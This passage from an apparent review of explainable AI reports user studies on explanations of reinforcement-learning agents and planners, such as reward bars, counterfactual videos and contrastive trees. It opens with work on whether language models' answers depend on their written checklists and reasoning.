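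In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on tasks in which a written intermediate step fully determines the answer. In one task, a model grades a chemistry answer by filling in a checklist and adding up the points. The researchers changed some of the entries and prompted the model for the grade again.

In a fact-checking task, twelve language models often failed to adjust their verdicts when their checklists were edited. On average, their verdicts matched their own checklists 72 per cent of the time, but matched both before and after the edit only 49 per cent of the time. Checking only whether verdicts agreed with checklists would have overestimated how much the verdicts depended on them.

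The researchers then had eight models pass the checklist to a program that calculated the answer. In most cases, this reduced the gap between the two measures to less than 3 percentage points. The result supports letting code make the final choice wherever that choice can be written as a rule.

A model that doesn't follow an edit to the checklist may still have used the original text. The edit could contradict evidence still available to the model, and following that evidence might be sensible. Telling models to trust the checklist above everything else helped in some tasks and hurt in others.

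In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered a model's reasoning as it moved through a small grid to collect a key and open a door. They also interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced the model to choose a move. Its preferred move usually stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning, so a prediction in the second half may describe a choice the model has already made.

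The text still strongly influenced the model's choices. The researchers inserted a sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct. The model switched to that move every time if it had given the move it would otherwise have made a probability below 70 per cent, and 62.5 per cent of the time if that probability was at least 95 per cent. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6 per cent of cases. However, the inserted sentence recommended a move instead of predicting its result, so the experiment doesn't show that predictions have the same influence. In three cases, the model chose to walk into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly said that its way was blocked.

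An engineer can test a single WebDreamer decision this way by rewriting the prediction for "Office Products" to say that the click leads to the right page, then having the model score the options again with everything else unchanged. Because the ratings vary, the engineer should repeat the test and compare the results with those from a rewording of the same length that keeps the original meaning. If only the changed prediction makes the agent click "Office Products", the choice depended on what the model predicted there. If the agent still clicks "Electronics", the engineer can show the user the original prediction as something the model wrote, but not as the reason for the choice.

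## Do these explanations help people understand and judge the system?

Researchers have measured how explanations affect people's satisfaction, their trust, and their ability to predict the system's next action, identify its priorities and detect its mistakes. An explanation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, a passenger may like the explanation of a lane change and trust the car more after reading it, but be no better at predicting what the car will do behind the next slow vehicle.

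Researchers usually measure satisfaction and trust with questionnaire ratings. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such ratings show what people think of an explanation but not whether it helps them do anything. They recommend testing what people can do with the explanation, such as predict the system's next action or identify its goal. Predictions are easy to score, but people can sometimes guess correctly, and the explanation can't mention the action without giving away the answer. To test whether people can identify the goal, researchers have to train several versions of the system with different reward functions, so that each question has a known answer.

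### When is more trust a good result?

Suppose a self-driving car chooses well in 95 per cent of its lane changes on the open motorway but in only 60 per cent near roadworks. An explanation that persuaded passengers to accept every lane change would raise their trust too far near roadworks. A better explanation would help them accept the good choices and question the bad ones. To test this, researchers need to show people both good and bad choices and record which ones they accept.

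Chen and colleagues measured trust without a test of this kind. They showed 100 people a robot's routes on three grid maps, with seven types of explanation. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how well they understood each explanation and how much they trusted it to be correct. Both ratings were higher when the robot gave the shortest route as its reason for a move than when it only stated the move. Every route in the study was optimal, so this trust was deserved. But the same explanation for a needlessly long route might have raised trust just as much. The same doubt applies to the small rise in trust that CEMA's explanations produced.

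### Feeling that you understand

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether people who feel they understand an explanation really do. They trained four versions of a program that plays Ms. Pacman, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. They showed 100 people positions from the game, each with an explanation of one version's behaviour in that position, and asked them to pick that version's goal from the four, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

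| Explanation | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Video of the program in a similar position during training | 53.0 |
| Rewards the program expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7 |
| Image highlighting what most influenced the next action | 22.5 |

The two explanations that looked ahead did better than the two that covered only the next action. This is encouraging for planners, whose records consist largely of predicted futures. But most of the second method's advantage over guessing came from one goal, losing a life. It was the only goal with negative rewards, so people could recognise it from the minus signs, and they got it right 50.5 per cent of the time. On the other three goals they did little better than chance. The forecast showed when rewards would arrive and how large they would be, but not what the program would do to earn them.

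Participants were often overconfident. When they saw a description of the next action, their more confident answers were less likely to be right. Their ratings of how well they understood each type of explanation did not correlate with their accuracy, so a company that picks the explanation users call clearest might not pick one that helps them answer correctly.

### Identifying what the system values

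Reward decomposition has done well in tests of whether people can identify a system's priorities. Septon and colleagues showed people several versions of a simulated car or a Pacman program that had learned different priorities. Participants compared pairs of reward components, such as speed and driving in the right-hand lane, and judged whether the program gave one more priority or gave both equal priority. After exclusions, the driving study included 127 people and the Pacman study included 159.

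Participants saw either typical moments from the program's behaviour or a "policy summary", a selection of moments in which the choice of action made a large difference to the expected reward. In each group, some saw the moments as videos and the rest saw still images with bar charts of the reward components. The bar charts significantly improved performance in both studies, but the policy summary helped only in Pacman.

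Combining bars with videos of important moments may have helped when priorities were close. One simulated car earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Without bars, people got 18 per cent of the comparisons right for this car when they saw videos of typical moments, and 26 per cent when they saw videos of important ones. With bars, they got 44 and 55 per cent right, although the difference between those two could be due to chance.

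Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have favored reward bars, since the bars nearly show the answer. They would be less useful to someone who wanted to know where the car would be in five seconds.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) added a view of the alternative future. Its videos show the simulated car's actual path, and a red rectangle marks where the car would have gone if it had started with its second-best action and then driven as usual. In the first of two studies, 115 people each saw one type of explanation. In the second, 49 people each saw three types. The table gives the percentage of correct comparisons between priorities, and satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 7.

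| Explanation | Correct, first study | Correct, second study | Satisfaction, first study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the car's driving only | 31 | not tested | 5.40 |
| Video of both outcomes | 42 | 40 | 4.90 |
| Reward bars | 45 | 48 | 5.06 |
| Video and bars together | 64 | 63 | 5.29 |

The combination clearly worked best, but 53 per cent of participants in the second study ranked it last of the three, and 57 per cent ranked the video of both outcomes first. A company that relied on users' preferences would have dropped the most effective explanation. Satisfaction ratings hardly varied, and the people who learned least gave the highest average rating.

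It is less clear why the combination worked. Amitai and colleagues describe the bars and the video as complementary because the bars show why the car preferred an action and the video shows what would follow. But the bars-only version covered only the chosen action, while the combined version had bars for both actions. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from comparing two sets of bars, which wouldn't require a video.

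### Noticing a mistake

Anderson and colleagues ran an early test of reward bars in 2019, with 124 people who had no training in AI. Participants watched a program play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four areas of the map at each of 14 decision points. One group saw only the game. The other three also saw saliency maps, reward bars, or both. Saliency maps highlight the parts of the input that most affected the program's estimates. At each decision point, participants predicted the attack before they saw any explanation. At the end they described how the program made its decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions.

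People who saw both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither. The evidence for the bars alone was stronger than for the saliency maps alone. But the explanations didn't consistently improve predictions, and no group got better at predicting during the session. When the program made a counterintuitive choice, every group could do worse than random guessing.

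The program's value estimates also had a flaw. While learning, the program had sometimes attacked its own side at random, and its estimates still included penalties for such attacks. It therefore predicted that it would lose points for harming allies even when it was about to attack an enemy, although the trained program never seemed to attack an ally if it had another option. Eight participants noticed this flaw, and all eight had seen the reward bars. The bars faithfully showed the estimates the program used, so they exposed a false prediction that was hard to see from its play.

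Eight is still a small minority of those who saw the bars. Nobody had told participants to look for a flaw, so this was a harder test than the coffee-making study described earlier, where people knew the robot had failed and had to find out why. It is probably also closer to a passenger's situation, since passengers seldom know in advance which of the car's decisions is bad.

### Would planners give the same results?

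The programs in the tests of reward bars and goal identification took the action with the highest learned value, without planning. The findings about how people read bar charts and videos should still mostly apply to planners, since a planner's reward components can be shown in the same kind of chart. The mismatch between satisfaction and accuracy probably applies too, because it concerns people more than programs.

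The studies offer much less evidence on how people would interpret a planner's predictions. Amitai and colleagues generated the alternative paths by running the driving simulator, so their videos showed what would have happened in the simulator. A planner's saved rollout shows what its forward model predicted, which may be wrong. A passenger who watches a realistic video of a predicted crash may assume that the crash would have happened if the car had acted differently. None of these participants had to judge whether a predicted future was plausible. The developers who searched the Tug of War planner's trees did, but they were experts.

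Planners would make it easier to show how the consequences of different actions differ. In the highway simulator, a car that took one different action could often return to its original path almost at once, leaving the two paths nearly identical. A planner's candidates often last several seconds, so their consequences have time to diverge. But Amitai and colleagues used the second-best candidate as the foil, and that would be a poor choice for a planner that uses the cross-entropy method, because the top candidates are nearly identical.

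### Complete or contrastive?

van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, describe a method that comes closer to planning, because it simulates futures in order to explain. In their example, a program has to cross a small grid without entering a trap or meeting a monster. A user asks why it goes up and then right instead of going right until it reaches a wall and then up. To answer, the method builds a policy that follows the user's suggestion, by adding a second set of values to the ones the program has learned:

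$$Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a)$$

*Q*ₜ is the learned value of action *a* in state *s*, and *Q*<sub>I</sub> is extra value for the actions the user suggested. The extra value fades with distance from the current state, so the new policy, based on *Q*<sub>f</sub>, starts with the user's route and gradually returns to the program's usual behaviour. A model of the world then simulates both policies, and the explanation lists the consequences that occur under only one of them.

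An explanation that lists only the consequences unique to the chosen route will leave out a trap on the user's route, which may be the best reason to avoid that route. Van der Waa and colleagues also describe a version that lists the consequences unique to each route, so it would include the trap.

Researchers showed 82 people pairs of example explanations for the grid world and asked which one better helped them understand the program's behaviour. People tended to prefer explanations that gave ample information and covered the whole policy instead of a single action. The researchers suspect that explaining one action seemed trivial because the best move in such a simple world was usually obvious. They asked only about preferences and did not test understanding.

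*(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) later tested this, and its results cast some doubt on the view that good explanations are contrastive. Participants predicted how a character called Bob would move in a maze. They had memorised the strategy of another character, Alice, who went up in one half of the maze, down in the other, and stayed put if blocked. A complete explanation was a decision tree that gave Bob's move in every position. A contrastive explanation was a similar tree that gave only "same as Alice" wherever Bob moved as she would.

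The researchers varied the size of both trees. Small trees had four or five end points, and large ones had nine or ten. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions and the statistically significant differences in speed and perceived difficulty.

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Correct with complete | Correct with contrastive | Significant advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 86 | 80 | Complete felt easier |
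| Small | Large | 83 | 72 | Complete was faster and felt easier |
| Large | Large | 90 | 80 | Complete was faster |
| Large | Small | 84 | 92 | None |

The complete trees had an advantage in every case except the one where the contrastive tree was smaller, and they were not significantly worse in that case. A plausible explanation is that a contrastive tree makes people recall Alice's strategy and work out her move, which takes effort even when the tree is short. Narayanan and colleagues mention this possibility but did not test it.

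"Never worse" slightly overstates the evidence. In the bottom row, people got 92 per cent right with contrastive trees and 84 per cent with complete ones. After excluding people who failed the practice questions, the study kept only 51 of its 87 participants, too few to tell whether a difference of that size was real. The researchers also expect contrastive explanations to compare more favourably when complete ones are much larger than the trees in the study, as they would be for most real planners.

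The study compared two ways of describing what Bob would do. His strategy was a set of randomly generated rules, so he had no reasons for his moves. A passenger who asks why the car didn't follow the vehicle ahead already has the alternative in mind and doesn't need to memorise a second driver's strategy. The result is therefore stronger evidence against describing a system's whole behaviour by reference to another system than against answering "why not" questions with a comparison.

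### When shorter explanations cost understanding

Chen and colleagues tested another way to shorten explanations. Their program looks for critical places on the robot's route, where the best and worst moves lead to clearly different results. At one such place on their example map, moving east leaves an expected 5.7 steps and moving south leaves 9.7. The short explanation covers only the critical moves, with a note that all other choices lead to equivalent routes.

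The short version saved reading time, but participants rated their understanding and trust lower than with the full list of moves. When they had to choose, 58 per cent preferred the full list and 26 per cent preferred the short version. Adding reasons to the critical moves did not raise participants' ratings of their understanding, although the researchers had predicted it would.

These ratings don't show that people learned less from the short version. Someone who wants to know which decisions mattered doesn't need the moves that made no difference, but someone who has to follow the robot's route needs every move. To find out what people missed because of the omissions, the researchers would have had to ask them factual questions about the route.

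More information can also make people perform worse. In the strategy game, people who saw both saliency maps and reward bars made the worst predictions at three of the 14 decision points, and people who saw neither made the best. At one of these points, the program attacked the weakest enemy. People in the group without explanations worked out this rule themselves, while some who saw both explanations tried to take everything into account. The group with both explanations also ran out of time more often than the other three groups combined.

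In Amitai and colleagues' studies, by contrast, participants answered best when given the longest explanation, because they needed to know both the car's priorities and what its actions led to. Amitai and colleagues suggest that a system could start with a short explanation and let users ask for more, but users who are confident and wrong may never ask.

### Explaining by purpose

People often explain behaviour by its purpose, even when a machine is driving. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024) showed 54 people short animations of traffic. They asked them to describe one car's actions, explain why it took those actions rather than others, say what had influenced it, and think of changes that would have made it act differently. Even when people only had to describe what the car did, 38 per cent of their descriptions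 mentioned goals or intentions.

Another 382 people rated the explanations, but not the plain descriptions. Explanations that gave the car's reasons or influences scored slightly higher for quality than those that said what would have had to be different. The best predictor of a high score was how much an explanation seemed to refer to the car's goals, desires or intentions. It made no difference whether the writer had been thinking of a self-driving car or an ordinary one.

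The low scores for counterfactuals apply only to the kind this study's prompt called for, such as "If there had been no pedestrians, the car would not have stopped." That sentence gives a cause but not a purpose. A counterfactual that changes the car's action instead, such as "If the car had not stopped, it would have hit the pedestrians," makes the purpose obvious. A planner's record supplies this second kind directly, because it contains the predicted result of driving on.

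This study doesn't show that explanations by purpose are more accurate or more useful, because the writers were guessing why animated cars acted as they did and the raters judged only how the explanations seemed. They rated whether an explanation would let them judge when to trust the car, but they never had to make that judgement. Gyevnar and colleagues leave open whether explanations by purpose help people predict what a car will do.

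### Does a planner have intentions?

*Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) describes a way to attribute intentions to a system from its behaviour alone. It illustrates the need with a cook who puts a pot of water on the hob. The cook needs a pot and a hob, but we explain the action by the intention to boil something. *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (2025) applies the method to cars. Researchers write a list of possible desires, such as stopping at a stop sign, and define each by the situations in which it applies and the action that would fulfil it. From recordings, they estimate how often the car takes each action and what happens next. The intention to fulfil a desire *d* from state *s* is then a probability:

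$$I_d(s) = \Pr(\text{the car reaches a situation where } d \text{ applies and fulfils it} \mid s)$$

Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, points out that this number mixes up what the system tends to choose with what its surroundings allow. Suppose one car could always stop for a waiting pedestrian but does so only 60 per cent of the time. Another always stops when it can, but in 40 per cent of cases the pedestrian has gone before it arrives. Both have an intention of 0.6 to let the pedestrian cross. Montese proposes also calculating the highest value the car could reach if it always acted to fulfil that desire. This is 1 for the first car and 0.6 for the second, so only the first could do better by choosing differently.

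In Montese's example, the method explains that a car stopped because "it had a high intention to avoid collisions". That intention is a number summarising how such cars have behaved in similar situations, although the wording makes it sound like a cause. The number can help an engineer find a car that often ignores stop signs, but it doesn't show what the planner predicted or how it scored the alternatives. If the recordings show cars stopping for both red lights and pedestrians at the same junction, the method may attribute the stop to the wrong one. It can also only find desires that someone has put on the list. Montese reports no tests with users.

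When the planner's record is available, an engineer can check a stated purpose against it. "The car stopped to avoid hitting the pedestrian" is a fair summary if the planner predicted a collision for the candidates that kept moving, and would have chosen to drive on if collisions weren't penalized. The summary is also useful because the same purpose applies in many situations. For example, it leads a passenger to expect correctly that the car would swerve if it couldn't stop in time.

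A statement of purpose misleads when it suggests a broader aim than the reward contains. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) makes this point about a program that had learned to play Pacman. The program had no information about the game's rules and only maximised its reward, so its decisions "may happen to match our own" without being made for the same purposes. The Lunar Lander programs described earlier are a clear example because they only seemed to fire their engines to avoid crashing.

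Gyevnar and colleagues also warn that if a company explains an accident by saying the car "wanted" to save time, people may think about the car's character instead of the engineers who decided how much weight to give to saving time. "The planner gave up some safety margin for speed, using weights that its designers set" sounds less natural but makes clear who is responsible.

An engineer can test an explanation that gives the planner a purpose by finding a situation in which a different purpose would lead to a different action. For example, "The car stopped to let the pedestrian cross" suggests politeness, but a planner whose reward penalises only collisions, delay and discomfort may drive in front of a pedestrian whenever it predicts a large enough gap. The engineer can simulate a slower pedestrian and see whether the car still waits.
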